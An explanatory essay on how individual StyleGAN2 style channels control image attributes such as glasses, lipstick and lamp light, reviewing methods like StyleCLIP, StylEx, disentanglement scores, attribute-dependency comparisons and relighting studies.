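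Only one of *StyleCLIP*'s three editing methods, the "global direction" method, works in StyleSpace. The user supplies a description of the target and a neutral description, such as "a sports car" and "a car". Patashnik and colleagues put each into many sentence templates, such as "a bad photo of a …", and averaged CLIP's vectors for the resulting sentences to reduce the influence of wording. The difference between the two averages, Δt, is the direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to making a car sportier.

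The next step is to find which style channels move pictures in that direction. For each channel c, they generated 100 pairs of images, with the channel five standard deviations up in one and five down in the other. The difference between the CLIP vectors of the pair is Δi_c. On the assumption that the same change has roughly the same direction for text and images, the relevance of the channel is the average projection:

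$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_s[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t]$$

The edit changes each channel in proportion to its relevance, but leaves a channel unchanged if the absolute value of its relevance is below a threshold β. Suppose three channels have relevances of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.02. Only the first changes when β is 0.2. Lowering β to 0.1 also changes the second, by 40 per cent as much as the first.

Unlike the ratio θ, this relevance is measured by changing the channel and seeing how the picture changes. A gender channel that only correlates with lipstick should therefore score low for "lipstick" if changing it adds none. But the change is measured with CLIP, which learned what words mean from captioned pictures. If those captions and pictures connect grey hair with old age, a channel that adds wrinkles will score somewhat higher for "grey hair" even if it leaves the hair unchanged.

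The results for "grey hair" fit this. At a high threshold, the edit changed only the hair colour. As Patashnik and colleagues lowered the threshold, wrinkles appeared and the face changed shape. They present the threshold as a useful control, because someone who wants a person to look older will want several of these changes together. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, their edits looked very similar to those Wu and colleagues made with single channels.

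By default, however, their demonstration changed 20 channels for real faces and 100 for real cars. An ordinary phrase seldom corresponds to just one channel, and neat cases such as (6,501) for a smile are selected from messier results. The method also had trouble with changes that no fixed combination of channels could make. It gave a portrait some of Donald Trump's general features, such as blonde hair and squinting eyes, but not his specific identity. It turned tigers into lions easily but sometimes failed to turn them into wolves, which requires a larger change of shape.

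### Channels that change a classifier's answer

*Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper from Google, uses style channels to find out what image classifiers rely on. Its system, StylEx, looks for a few channels that change a classifier's output and shows the edited pictures to a person. If the classifier sorts faces into "old" and "young", and adding glasses shifts its output towards "old", the person can see that glasses affect its output.

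StylEx normally uses the classifier to train a new StyleGAN2. An encoder turns each training photograph into a vector w, and the generator reconstructs the photograph from w and the classifier's output for it. An extra term in the training objective penalises the generator if the classifier's output for the reconstruction differs from its output for the original. Because the classifier was trained with labels, the resulting channels are weaker evidence of what a network learns from unlabelled pictures.

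A search called AttFind then takes pictures that the classifier does not assign to a chosen class, raises and lowers each channel in every picture, and measures the average effect on the classifier's score for that class. It keeps the channel with the largest effect, sets aside the pictures in which that channel changed the score enough, and repeats the search on the rest.

The Google researchers then tested whether people could recognise what the channels did. Participants saw two animations of one channel's effect and picked which of two further animations showed the same channel, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For the perceived-age classifier, participants were right 98.3 per cent of the time with StylEx's top six channels and 85 per cent with six channels chosen from an ordinary StyleGAN2 by the example search. The corresponding figures were 96 and 78.3 per cent for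 perceived gender, 93.3 and 65 per cent for cats and dogs, and 91.6 and 91 per cent for healthy and sick leaves.

A different group of participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the channel with the most influence on perceived age, every participant used the word "glasses". All participants' descriptions shared at least one word for all but one of the StylEx channels, but for fewer than half of the channels found with the example search.

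This test is an independent check on the naming of channels, so the lower score for the example search matters. But it casts little doubt on the channels for smiles or lipstick, because the test didn't use those attributes as targets. It used broad categories such as age, and Wu and colleagues had already found no single channel for "young". The top six channels for such a category probably control a mix of attributes.

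Another comparison shows how much of this depended on the special training. The researchers changed up to ten channels and counted how many pictures the classifier then assigned to a different class:

| Classifier | Example search, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, classifier used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
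| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference. A generator trained without it already had the relevant channels, and the gain came from a better way of finding them. For retinal images, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas, so it had no channels for disease. The signs of disease are small and subtle, and a generator can apparently omit them and still make convincing pictures. Training without labels seems to yield channels for the prominent features of a collection, which may not include the features a doctor would look for.

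*Explaining in Style* states that the channels explain the classifier, and that the classifier's answers may reflect biases in its training. The glasses channel shows that this classifier treats glasses as a sign of age. It is not evidence about whether people who wear glasses are older, or whether glasses make them older.

### Naming channels without a fixed list

CelebA's labels cover only the attributes its makers thought to include, and someone has to think of an attribute before they can write a phrase for CLIP. To find out what else a generator can vary, researchers have to start from changes in the images and name them afterwards.

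At first, people named what the controls changed. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, another GAN design, trained on pictures of places. They generated 1,280 directions in its input space, each chosen to change one layer's feature maps as little as possible, and applied them to pictures of cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. Workers described in their own words what changed in each of 5,120 pairs of pictures. One wrote that snow appeared and that "It looks colder."

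The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, about half of which occurred only once. Since most descriptions mentioned several changes, Schwettmann and colleagues used regression to split the directions into one part for each word. To simplify, they assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". This vocabulary is far more open than CelebA's, but its entries are directions that can involve every number in the input, so we can't tell from it whether any single channel stands for "colder".

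Language models can now write the descriptions. In *LatentExplainer* (2024), Zhu, Choi and colleagues changed one internal variable of a generator step by step and gave the resulting row of pictures to GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text. They asked it to describe the pattern of change in one sentence, or to answer "No clear explanation" if there was none. They sampled several answers and kept the most typical one if the answers were similar enough. Otherwise, they recorded that the variable had no clear explanation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) takes a related approach to networks that analyse images.

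The agreement test can detect made-up answers that differ each time, but not a mistake that is repeated. If a channel changes both hair colour and skin texture and every answer mentions only the hair, the answers will agree perfectly.

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on diffusion models and variational autoencoders, two other kinds of image generator. *LatentGandr* (2026) notes that diffusion models lack the clearly defined semantic axes of GANs, so they may have fewer axes for such a method to name.

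*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2025) fits a chain of straight line segments through the latent space of a trained StyleGAN2 or BigGAN, without labels, to show how the space is organised. *StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (2024) trains an additional network on labelled pictures so that one new variable corresponds to each attribute, which avoids the search for existing channels. These variables are convenient controls, but because the labels determine what each one means, we learn little from them about what the generator had separated by itself.

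People still identify what some individual style channels do by eye. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* changed channels one at a time and compared the monkey faces before and after. Besides channels for the mouth, it found some for eye direction, eye size and the shape of the top of the head, none of which had labels. The procedure of Zhu and colleagues could in principle do the same for all 6,048 channels of the human face model. The number of channels returned as "No clear explanation" would be especially useful, because a search for glasses or smiles doesn't show how many channels control nothing that people have a word for.

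## How cleanly does a channel change one attribute and nothing else?

Wu and colleagues confirmed by eye that channel (6,501) controls the smile, but a person comparing pairs of faces could easily miss a slight change in age or skin tone. So they also ran two tests of how well StyleGAN2's internal numbers separate attributes. They checked how well each number predicted each attribute in unedited generated faces, and they measured how much editing one attribute changed the others.

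### Three scores for a code

A code is any list of internal numbers that describes an image, such as w or the styles. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores for comparing codes. Disentanglement is high when each number in the code matters for at most one attribute. Completeness is high when each attribute depends on only one number. Informativeness measures how accurately the whole code predicts the attributes.

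To calculate the scores, a researcher trains one regressor for each attribute, a model that predicts the attribute from the code, and records how much each number contributes to the prediction. Let R_ij be the contribution of number i to predicting attribute j, scaled so that the contributions for each attribute add up to 1. For a code of L numbers and K attributes, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give formulas equivalent to these:

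$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij} \qquad\qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij} \log_L R_{ij}$$

Here P_ij is the fraction of number i's total importance that goes to attribute j. D_i is 1 if number i matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. C_j is 1 if only one number predicts attribute j and 0 if all L numbers contribute equally. The code's disentanglement is the average of the D_i, with more weight on the numbers that matter more, and its completeness is the unweighted average of the C_j.

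Suppose a code has three numbers and there are two attributes:

| | Glasses | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Number 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Number 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each number matters for only one attribute, so disentanglement is 1. But glasses depend on two numbers, which lowers their completeness to 0.54. The smile has a completeness of 1, so the average completeness is 0.77.

Suppose a code has only two numbers, one equal to glasses plus smile and the other to glasses minus smile. A regressor can recover both attributes exactly by adding and subtracting, so informativeness is perfect. But both numbers matter equally for both attributes, so disentanglement and completeness are 0. Eastwood and colleagues use a linear mixture of this kind to show that a fully informative code can get the worst possible disentanglement score.

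### StyleSpace compared with Z, W and W+

Eastwood and Williams designed the scores for data whose true factors are known. Photographs don't come with those factors recorded, so Wu and colleagues estimated them with classifiers. They generated 500,000 faces from random z, recorded each face's w and styles, and ran 40 classifiers on it, one for each CelebA attribute. They kept the 31 attributes for which more than 5 per cent of the faces counted as positive and more than 5 per cent as negative. For each attribute, they used only the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, which were the top and bottom 2 per cent. They split each group equally between training and testing the regressors.

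W+ needed a separate test because it allows a different w at each layer. For this, they generated 500,000 faces from 18 random w vectors each. These faces looked somewhat less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. Because the two tests used different images, their scores can't be compared with each other:

| Score | Z (31 attributes) | W (31 attributes) | S (31 attributes) | W+ (25 attributes) | S (25 attributes) |
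|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

These scores can be roughly converted into counts. A number that matters equally for m of the 31 attributes has a disentanglement of 1 − log m / log 31, so 0.31 corresponds to about 11 attributes per number, 0.54 to about 5, and 0.75 to between 2 and 3. Similarly, the completeness scores correspond to each attribute depending on about 140 numbers in Z, 15 in W and 3 in S. Styles separate attributes much better than w does, but even in StyleSpace a number matters for more than one attribute on average.

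Part of the gain in completeness comes from the size of StyleSpace (S). The completeness score uses a logarithm whose base is the length of the code, so an attribute that depends equally on 15 numbers scores 0.57 in W, which has 512 numbers, and 0.70 in S, which has 9,088. Size doesn't explain the remaining difference, from 0.70 to 0.87. Comparing S with W+ is fairer because they are nearly the same size, and S still scores higher.

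Code size may also explain the small difference in informativeness between W and S, since the styles contain no information that w lacks. Eastwood and colleagues found that larger codes tend to score higher on informativeness. They tested autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, on pictures with seven known factors. Informativeness rose from 0.92 with a code of 7 numbers to 0.99 with 10 and 1.0 with 100.

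Using only the extreme faces makes the attributes easier to predict. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) used a linear classifier to predict attributes from Progressive GAN's input vector. It was right about eyeglasses for 95.6 per cent of faces with extreme scores and 80.1 per cent of generated faces in general. For age, the figures were 97.9 and 75.3 per cent. StyleSpace's informativeness of 0.99 would probably also be lower for ordinary faces.

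The disentanglement formula can give a low score to a number that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that such a number should score high, and gives an example where a code of this kind scores only 0.6. The effect can be stronger with 31 attributes. A number with 70 per cent of its importance on glasses and 1 per cent on each of the other 30 attributes scores 0.52. A number that splits its importance equally between glasses and age scores 0.80, although most people would call it less clean.

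More importantly, the scores measure how well styles predict attributes, and finding out what a style does to the picture requires changing it. StyleGAN2 computes all 9,088 styles from the same 512 numbers, so many styles must carry overlapping information. A regressor biased toward simple solutions may rely on only one of them, whether or not that style has the largest effect on the picture.

### Two earlier ways to edit a face

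Wu and colleagues compared their single-channel edits with two earlier methods, InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, both of which change many numbers at once.

InterFaceGAN uses labels. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces, scored them with a classifier, and took the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores for an attribute such as glasses. They then trained a linear classifier on most of these faces' codes to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction n, perpendicular to the boundary, is the editing direction. Moving a code z along it gives

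$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

where α sets the strength of the edit.

If the directions for two attributes are not perpendicular, editing one also moves the code along the other. Shen and colleagues corrected this by subtracting from the first direction, n₁, its overlap with the second, n₂, which gives n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂. For instance, if the direction for glasses is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for age is (0, 1), the overlap is 0.8 and the corrected direction for glasses is (0.6, 0), so an edit along it leaves the age coordinate unchanged.

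Separating glasses from age required this correction because older people wore glasses more often, both in the photographs and in the generated faces. In Progressive GAN, moving a code towards glasses raised the age score a lot, but moving it towards old age barely changed the glasses score. The angle between the two directions can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same for both edits.

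One possible cause is the age classifier. In *Explaining in Style*, the channel that most influenced an age classifier was one people described as "glasses". If Shen and colleagues' classifier also associated glasses with age, adding glasses would raise its score even on an otherwise unchanged face. This is probably not the whole explanation, because adding glasses also changed the age and gender of the faces in their examples.

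In StyleGAN's Z space, making the directions for age and glasses perpendicular separated the two attributes. In W, the directions were already almost perpendicular, so this correction had hardly any effect, yet editing age could still add glasses. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee independent changes in the picture. Shen and colleagues suggest that a linear boundary may not fit W's more complicated distribution very accurately.

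*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds its directions without labels. It samples a million w vectors and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. In the face model, the first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85 per cent of the variance and nearly all of a face's overall appearance. A person then moves a slider for each component, looks at the pictures, and names the useful components.

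A direction of large variation can change more than one attribute. The second component of the face model mixed head rotation with gender. Härkönen and colleagues got a purer rotation by applying the component only to the first three layers. Even with such restrictions, some attributes still changed together. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, perhaps because advertisements show sports cars there, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

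Some of their edits also worked on only some faces. Their wrinkle edit aged adults but had no significant effect on children, and their lipstick edit did little to male faces. They call these "disallowed combinations" and note that some of the patterns they found may be limitations of their method. The method seems at least partly responsible for the lipstick result, because Wu and colleagues generated pictures of men with lipstick.

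### How much else does an edit change?

To compare the three methods, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency, or AD. It uses each classifier's raw score, called a logit, before conversion to a probability. An edit towards a target attribute t changes the score of every other attribute i by some amount Δl_i. Dividing by σ(l_i), the standard deviation of that score over many generated faces, puts all the attributes on the same scale. The average over the k other attributes is

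$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Max-AD uses the largest of these changes in each picture instead of the average. Suppose an edit that turns hair grey changes the scores for wrinkles, glasses and smiling by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations. Its mean-AD is 0.3 and its max-AD is 0.6. If the classifiers were perfect, an edit that changed only its target attribute would score 0 on both.

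Weaker edits have smaller side effects, so Wu and colleagues compared the methods at equal edit strengths. For each method and each of the same 3,000 faces, they searched for the setting that changed the target attribute's score by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation. As a control, they left the code unchanged and drew new noise, which alters only small details. Any resulting change in the scores shows how unsteady the classifiers are.

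The comparison covered gender, grey hair and lipstick, for which all three methods had found a control. The single-channel edits had the lowest mean-AD and max-AD for all three attributes at every strength. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by FaceNet, a face-recognition network. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and its lipstick edit sometimes turned the face into a different person's. GANSpace's lipstick edit made the skin lighter or darker, and its grey-hair edit aged the rest of the face.

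This is good evidence that single channels can give cleaner edits than directions in W. But all three attributes are among the sixteen for which Wu and colleagues had already found a clean channel. The comparison doesn't cover the ten attributes, such as "young" and "high cheekbones", for which they found none. If two attributes are correlated in the photographs, as lip size and skin colour are, a generator can match the photographs without a separate control for each.

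To keep the edits realistic, Wu and colleagues left out the quarter of faces with the lowest classifier scores for the target attribute. For lipstick, that quarter probably included many men, whose faces are the hardest test of whether lipstick can change without changing gender.

They also limited how strong an edit could be, choosing the maximum by eye so that almost all the results still looked realistic. They warn that classifiers give unexpected answers beyond that point. Shen and colleagues saw the same problem with InterFaceGAN, whose edits worked well near the boundary but no longer showed the same person when pushed too far. They put the limit at a distance of 5, which fewer than one in a million random codes would exceed. A channel's effect may therefore be clean only over the range of values that were common during training.

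### Classifiers that mix up attributes

Attribute dependency (AD) relies on classifiers trained on labelled photographs, in which some attributes also tend to occur together. Few men in these photographs wear lipstick, so a lipstick classifier can learn to use the features of a woman's face as well as lip colour. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man who was clearly wearing it. Their grey-hair classifier detected grey hair on men but could miss it on women.

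This is why they measured changes in the score, which in their classifiers is negative when the attribute is present. For one face, the score was 4.24 with the strongest lipstick and rose to about 5.6 as the lipstick faded. The classifier labelled the face "no lipstick" throughout, but the score still changed by about 1.4. The difference would have been hard to see in probabilities, because the chance of no lipstick rose only from 98.6 to 99.6 per cent.

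Measuring changes doesn't completely remove the classifiers' biases. If a gender classifier associates lipstick with women, adding lipstick changes its score even when nothing else in the picture changes. AD would count this as a side effect and make the edit look less clean than it is. But AD misses any change that none of the classifiers covers, such as a different background or ear shape. These errors affect all three methods, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the AD values.

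### Why real photographs are harder to edit

All of these tests used faces that StyleGAN2 generated from codes it had produced itself. Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which means finding a code that reproduces the photograph. Of the spaces that Wu and colleagues searched for such a code, StyleSpace gave the closest match to the photograph but the worst edits.

This happens because a search through all 9,088 dimensions can leave the much smaller surface where StyleGAN2's own styles lie, and reach combinations of styles that never occurred in training. Such a combination may reproduce the photograph very well, but changing one style may not have its usual effect.

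A toy generator might output the product of two styles that were always about equal in training. The normal way to produce a target output of 9 is 3 × 3, but a search that allows any values might find 90 × 0.1, which matches the target equally well. Adding 1 to the second style then changes the output to 12 in the normal case and to 99 in the other.

As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that predicts the styles directly from a photograph, and then refined its prediction with a search of 50 steps instead of a few thousand. They think the encoder places photographs closer to normal styles, and that the short search recovers detail without moving far from them. This let them edit smiles, lipstick and goatees in real photographs without visible artefacts.

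Later tests on real photographs have been less favourable to StyleSpace. In December 2025, He, Lesné and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets*, compared ways of adding and removing glasses. With the same encoder, they measured how similar the edited face was to the original according to a face-recognition network, where 1 means identical:

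| Edit | InterFaceGAN | StyleSpace |
|---|---|---|
| Adding glasses | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| Removing glasses | 0.744 | 0.704 |

A glasses classifier also agreed with the intended result more often for InterFaceGAN (97.3 per cent) than for StyleSpace (89.1 per cent). With another encoder, the gap in similarity was wider. These results show that StyleSpace's advantage in the AD comparison doesn't automatically carry over to photographs. They don't contradict that comparison, which used generated faces, other attributes and edits of matched strength.

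### Glasses with age, and bangs with gender

He and colleagues also tried to separate glasses from everything else. They collected two sets of photographs, one of people with glasses and one without, and used no other labels. An encoder turned each photograph into a W+ code, and a new network split the code into a common part, meant for what both sets share, and a "salient" part, meant only for the glasses. The training penalised the network if the common part revealed which set a face came from.

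He and colleagues then tested how well a simple classifier could identify attributes from each part, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. It detected glasses with 98 per cent accuracy from the salient part and 52 per cent from the common part. For smiles, its accuracy was 52 per cent from the salient part and 90 per cent from the common part. But it could also use the salient part to tell whether someone was young or old, with 63 per cent accuracy. They attribute this to the photographs, in which the people with glasses were older on average. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points between repetitions of the test.

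In another version, one set contained people with glasses who weren't smiling, and the other contained smiling people without glasses. The network now produced separate parts for glasses and smiles. The glasses part predicted glasses with 90 per cent accuracy and smiles with 56 per cent, while the smile part predicted smiles with 91 per cent accuracy and glasses with 54 per cent. Glasses and smiles are almost uncorrelated in the photographs, which probably made them easier to separate than glasses and age.

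Adding bangs to a man's face is a harder case, because most people with bangs in the photographs are women. Shabrina, Putri and colleagues tested this in *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (December 2025), using an existing method that turns a written phrase into a change in all 18 layers of W+. The edit added bangs but also gave the men traces of make-up and changed features associated with gender. Wu and colleagues had found eight single channels for bangs in StyleGAN2's face model, so at least some of this mixing probably comes from changing every layer at once.

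To keep hairstyle edits from changing other attributes, Shabrina and colleagues allowed changes only in layers 4 to 7, which they associate with hairstyles, and froze the rest. The new pictures kept more of each man's appearance. They also report that the change in gender and make-up fell to nearly zero, but they measured this in the frozen layers, where freezing guaranteed that result. The layers they left open still have some control over gender, because the gender channel that Wu and colleagues identified, (9,6), takes its value from layer 7 of W+.

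## Does the lamp channel capture how light spreads through a room?

A lamp channel is a harder test than a glasses channel of whether a generator has learned something about how the world works. A generator can add glasses by changing only a small part of the picture, but a lamp affects most of a room. Nearby walls brighten more than distant ones, surfaces facing the lamp brighten more than surfaces at an angle, a wardrobe casts a shadow, and a pale ceiling reflects some of the light back down. These effects depend on the room, so a generator can't reproduce them by drawing the same bright patch every time.

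Light also obeys a rule of addition. *Light-A-Video* (2025), which deals with changing the lighting in videos, writes a picture as **I** = **T**L, where L describes the light sources and the matrix **T** describes how their light reaches the camera by way of the scene. It follows that a room lit by two sources looks like the sum of the room lit by each:

$$\mathbf{T}(L_{\text{lamp}} + L_{\text{day}}) = \mathbf{T}L_{\text{lamp}} + \mathbf{T}L_{\text{day}}$$

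If a patch of wall has a brightness of 6 with only the lamp on and 3 with only daylight, it has a brightness of 9 with both. Amounts of light add this way, but the pixel values of ordinary photographs don't add as neatly because cameras adjust exposure and contrast.

In their bedroom model, Wu and colleagues labelled channel (11,17) "Lamp on" and showed it changing independently of a curtain channel, (8,297), in the same picture. In the car model, channel (12,257) controls sunlight and doesn't affect the headlights. These pictures show that the controls are separate, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how the lamp channel changes the rest of the room.

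### Starting from the light on the wall

Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, looked for a lamp channel by starting from the wall. They used a different StyleGAN2 bedroom model, so their channel isn't (11,17). They generated 12 bedrooms, chose one in which a lamp cast light on a wall, and marked the lit patch by hand. Then they set each of the 5,120 feature-map styles to zero in turn, generated the picture again, and added up the changes inside the patch:

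$$\text{score}(s) = \sum |x - x'| \circ T$$

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the picture with style s set to zero, and T is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Cui and colleagues kept the channel with the highest score. They wanted a channel that controlled how light travels through the room, not just the shape of the lamp.

Setting a style to zero removes its feature map from the layer, so the score measures how much that map contributes to the patch. A channel that changed the wall's paint color could therefore also score highly, and a channel whose style was already close to zero in that picture would score low whatever it controlled.

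The five highest-scoring channels all affected the lighting, but they controlled slightly different aspects, including reflections, the size of the lampshade, the colour temperature (how warm or cool the light looks) and the angle of the light. The top channel came closest to changing the lighting as a whole.

Since the search selected channels for changing the wall, it is unsurprising that the top channel changed the wall in that picture. But the same channel also brightened the lamp, and it brightened lamps realistically in other generated bedrooms, though the search did not guarantee either result.

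Cui and colleagues used the same method to find a second channel, for light from windows. With two channels, it would be possible to test the addition rule without photographing a real room. Someone could generate the same bedroom with neither light, with only the lamp, with only the window light, and with both. The lamp should add the same amount of light in either case:

$$I_{\text{both}} - I_{\text{window}} = I_{\text{lamp}} - I_{\text{neither}}$$

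For example, if a patch has a brightness of 2 with neither light, 8 with the lamp alone and 5 with the window alone, its brightness should be 11 with both. The match would only be approximate, because the generator learned from photographs with adjusted exposure and contrast. This test could show that the generator models light poorly, but passing it wouldn't show that the generator captures how light spreads, since one that pasted two fixed bright patches into every room would also pass.

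### Dark patches and lamps that change together

Raising the lamp channel brightened lamps realistically, but setting it to a negative value often produced an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp. A real lamp can't add less than zero light, and when it is off, its shade looks like any other cloth in the room.

The dark patch may appear because a negative style reverses the sign of its feature map. If the map marks where the picture should be brighter, reversing it would make those places darker. The channel would then add or subtract brightness around the lamp rather than represent how much light the lamp gives off. However, negative values may be far outside the range that occurred in training, in which case the dark patch is weak evidence about how the channel works at normal settings.

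The channel also changed all the lamps in a picture at once, because a style scales its feature map equally at every position. Perhaps the training photographs rarely showed one bedside lamp on and the other off, so a single number for all the lamps was enough to match the photographs.

To change one lamp, Cui and colleagues applied the new style only within a mask M around it:

$$S = S_m \circ M + S_0 \circ (1 - M)$$

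Here S₀ contains the original styles, and S_m contains the same styles with the lamp channel changed. The mask's radius was 1.5 times the lamp's height or width, whichever was larger, and its effect faded with distance from the centre. In the paper's example, the left lamp brightened and the right one didn't. But the mask's size largely determines how far the change extends, so this result can't show whether the generator by itself would have spread one lamp's light over the right distance.

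### A second network for real photographs

To relight real photographs, Cui and colleagues generated pairs of bedrooms that differed only in the lamp channel, then trained a separate image-to-image network to turn one picture of each pair into the other. The network also received a number for the strength of the change. They chose this method over inversion, which finds StyleGAN2 codes for photographs, because inversion reproduced complicated rooms badly.

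The researchers avoided the dark patches by using only positive values of the lamp channel. In half the training examples, the network received the brightened picture and had to produce the original, so it learned to turn lamps off from pictures in which the lamps looked natural. A version trained with negative values made dark splotches over lamps and left some of their light on the ceiling.

For testing, they built Lonoff ("Lights on/off"), a set of 306 photographs of indoor spaces. They kept the camera still on a tripod while switching on different combinations of lights. This gave 206 pairs in which one photograph had some lights off and the other had them all on. Each method produced three versions of increasing brightness and was scored only on the best one.

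The second network had a mean squared error of 0.084. Two methods that inverted the photograph and then changed a lighting channel had errors of 0.115 and 0.153. Much of the difference probably comes from inversion, which distorted the rooms and often removed the lamps.

The comparison also didn't include the unedited photograph. Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* that a model that changes nothing sometimes gets the best score on standard measures of image similarity. So although the Lonoff result shows that the second network preserves a room better than inversion does, it is weaker evidence that the added light falls in the right places.

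The second network could adjust fires and road signs, although its training pictures showed only bedrooms. But when it turned off a torch, it left the torch's light on the table. It also missed some unlit lamps that looked different from those in generated bedrooms, and it treated a cat as a light source. Drawing a mask over the actual light corrected the cat error, but when the mask covered the cat, the cat lit up.

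The torch and the cat suggest that the second network learned to brighten or dim lamp-like regions without always connecting a light source to the light it casts. These failures don't show that StyleGAN2's lamp channel is faulty, because the second network has its own weights and these photographs were unlike anything the bedroom generator produces.

### One change that relights many rooms

In *StyLitGAN*, Bhattad and Forsyth (2022) relit generated rooms by adding offsets (fixed lists of numbers) to a picture's W+ code. They used a separate network to divide pictures into surface colour and the light falling on the surfaces. Then they searched 2,000 generated pictures for offsets that changed the light a lot but the surface colour very little. To rule out offsets that did almost nothing, they trained a classifier to tell from the picture which offset they had used. They ran the search with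 several versions of the dividing network, collected 160 offsets from the ten best runs, and selected 16.

Each offset had a similar effect in different rooms. The first two tended to switch on bedside lamps, and the fourth increased the light from outside the window. The same offset is used for every room, so it can't contain the positions of a particular room's lamps. The generator must get their positions from the rest of the code. Bhattad and Forsyth wrote that StyleGAN "knows where bedside lights and windows are", although their method can't target a chosen lamp.

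The relit rooms had soft shadows and light reflected between surfaces, but Bhattad and Forsyth judged the realism of these effects by eye. They also reported that adding relit bedrooms to the ordinary ones raised the FID from 5.01 to 14.23, and took this as strong evidence that the offsets produce lighting StyleGAN doesn't produce by itself. But unrealistic pictures would also raise the FID, so we can't tell from the increase alone whether the new lighting is right.

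*Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) reports that some of the offsets also brightened rooms by adding lamps that weren't there. The network it describes learned to relight rooms from photographs of the same rooms under different lights. It turns one photograph into a code for the scene and another into a code for the lighting, then combines the two codes into a new picture. It has no built-in formulas for how light travels and received no labels for lamps. But unlike StyleGAN2, it was trained on matched pairs of photographs, which show directly what changes when only the light changes.

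On rooms it had not seen, this network had an error of 0.222 after correction for overall colour, compared with 0.232 for an earlier method trained with lighting labels and 0.312 for leaving the photograph unchanged. The network also turned on bedside lamps in StyleGAN's pictures, although it had not trained on any bedrooms. When the researchers trained it on StyLitGAN's pictures instead, it added nonexistent lamps less often than StyLitGAN did.

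### Testing image generators against real light

More recent work is mostly about diffusion models. Its results can't establish what StyleGAN2's lamp channel does, because diffusion models learn from different data in a different way. But the results show how well image generators can handle light, and how to measure that ability.

Magar, Hertz and colleagues (2025), in *LightLab*, used the addition rule to make training pictures. They photographed 600 scenes with a lamp off and on, and subtracted one photograph from the other to isolate the lamp's light. They then added that light back at different strengths and in different colours:

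$$\mathbf{i}_{\text{relit}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{i}_{\text{amb}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{i}_{\text{change}}\,\mathbf{c}$$

Here **i**_amb is the scene without the lamp, **i**_change is the lamp's light, α and γ set their strengths, and **c** changes the lamp's colour. Magar and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on these pictures and on computer-rendered rooms.

The resulting model outperformed four earlier methods, but it lit candles as if they were light tubes. In one outdoor photograph, turning off a street light near the camera also removed red light from a distant pagoda. Magar and colleagues attribute this to their mostly indoor training pictures. The street light and the pagoda are close together in the picture, and the model seems to have relied too much on that closeness.

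Küchler and colleagues tested six image editors on 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes. Each pair showed the same scene with a round bulb on a stand switched off in one photograph and on in the other. They gave each editor one photograph from a pair and had it produce the other. To see where the bulb's light fell, they divided the new picture by the original, pixel by pixel, which largely cancels out the colour of the surfaces.

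Suppose two patches of wall each receive 10 units of background light and 5 from the bulb. With the bulb on, a white patch that reflects 80 per cent goes from 8 to 12 and a brown patch that reflects 20 per cent goes from 2 to 3, so the ratio is 1.5 for both. An editor might choose a brighter bulb or a different exposure, so Küchler and colleagues also standardised the ratios by subtracting the median and dividing by the median distance from it. After that, the error depends only on how the light is distributed across the picture.

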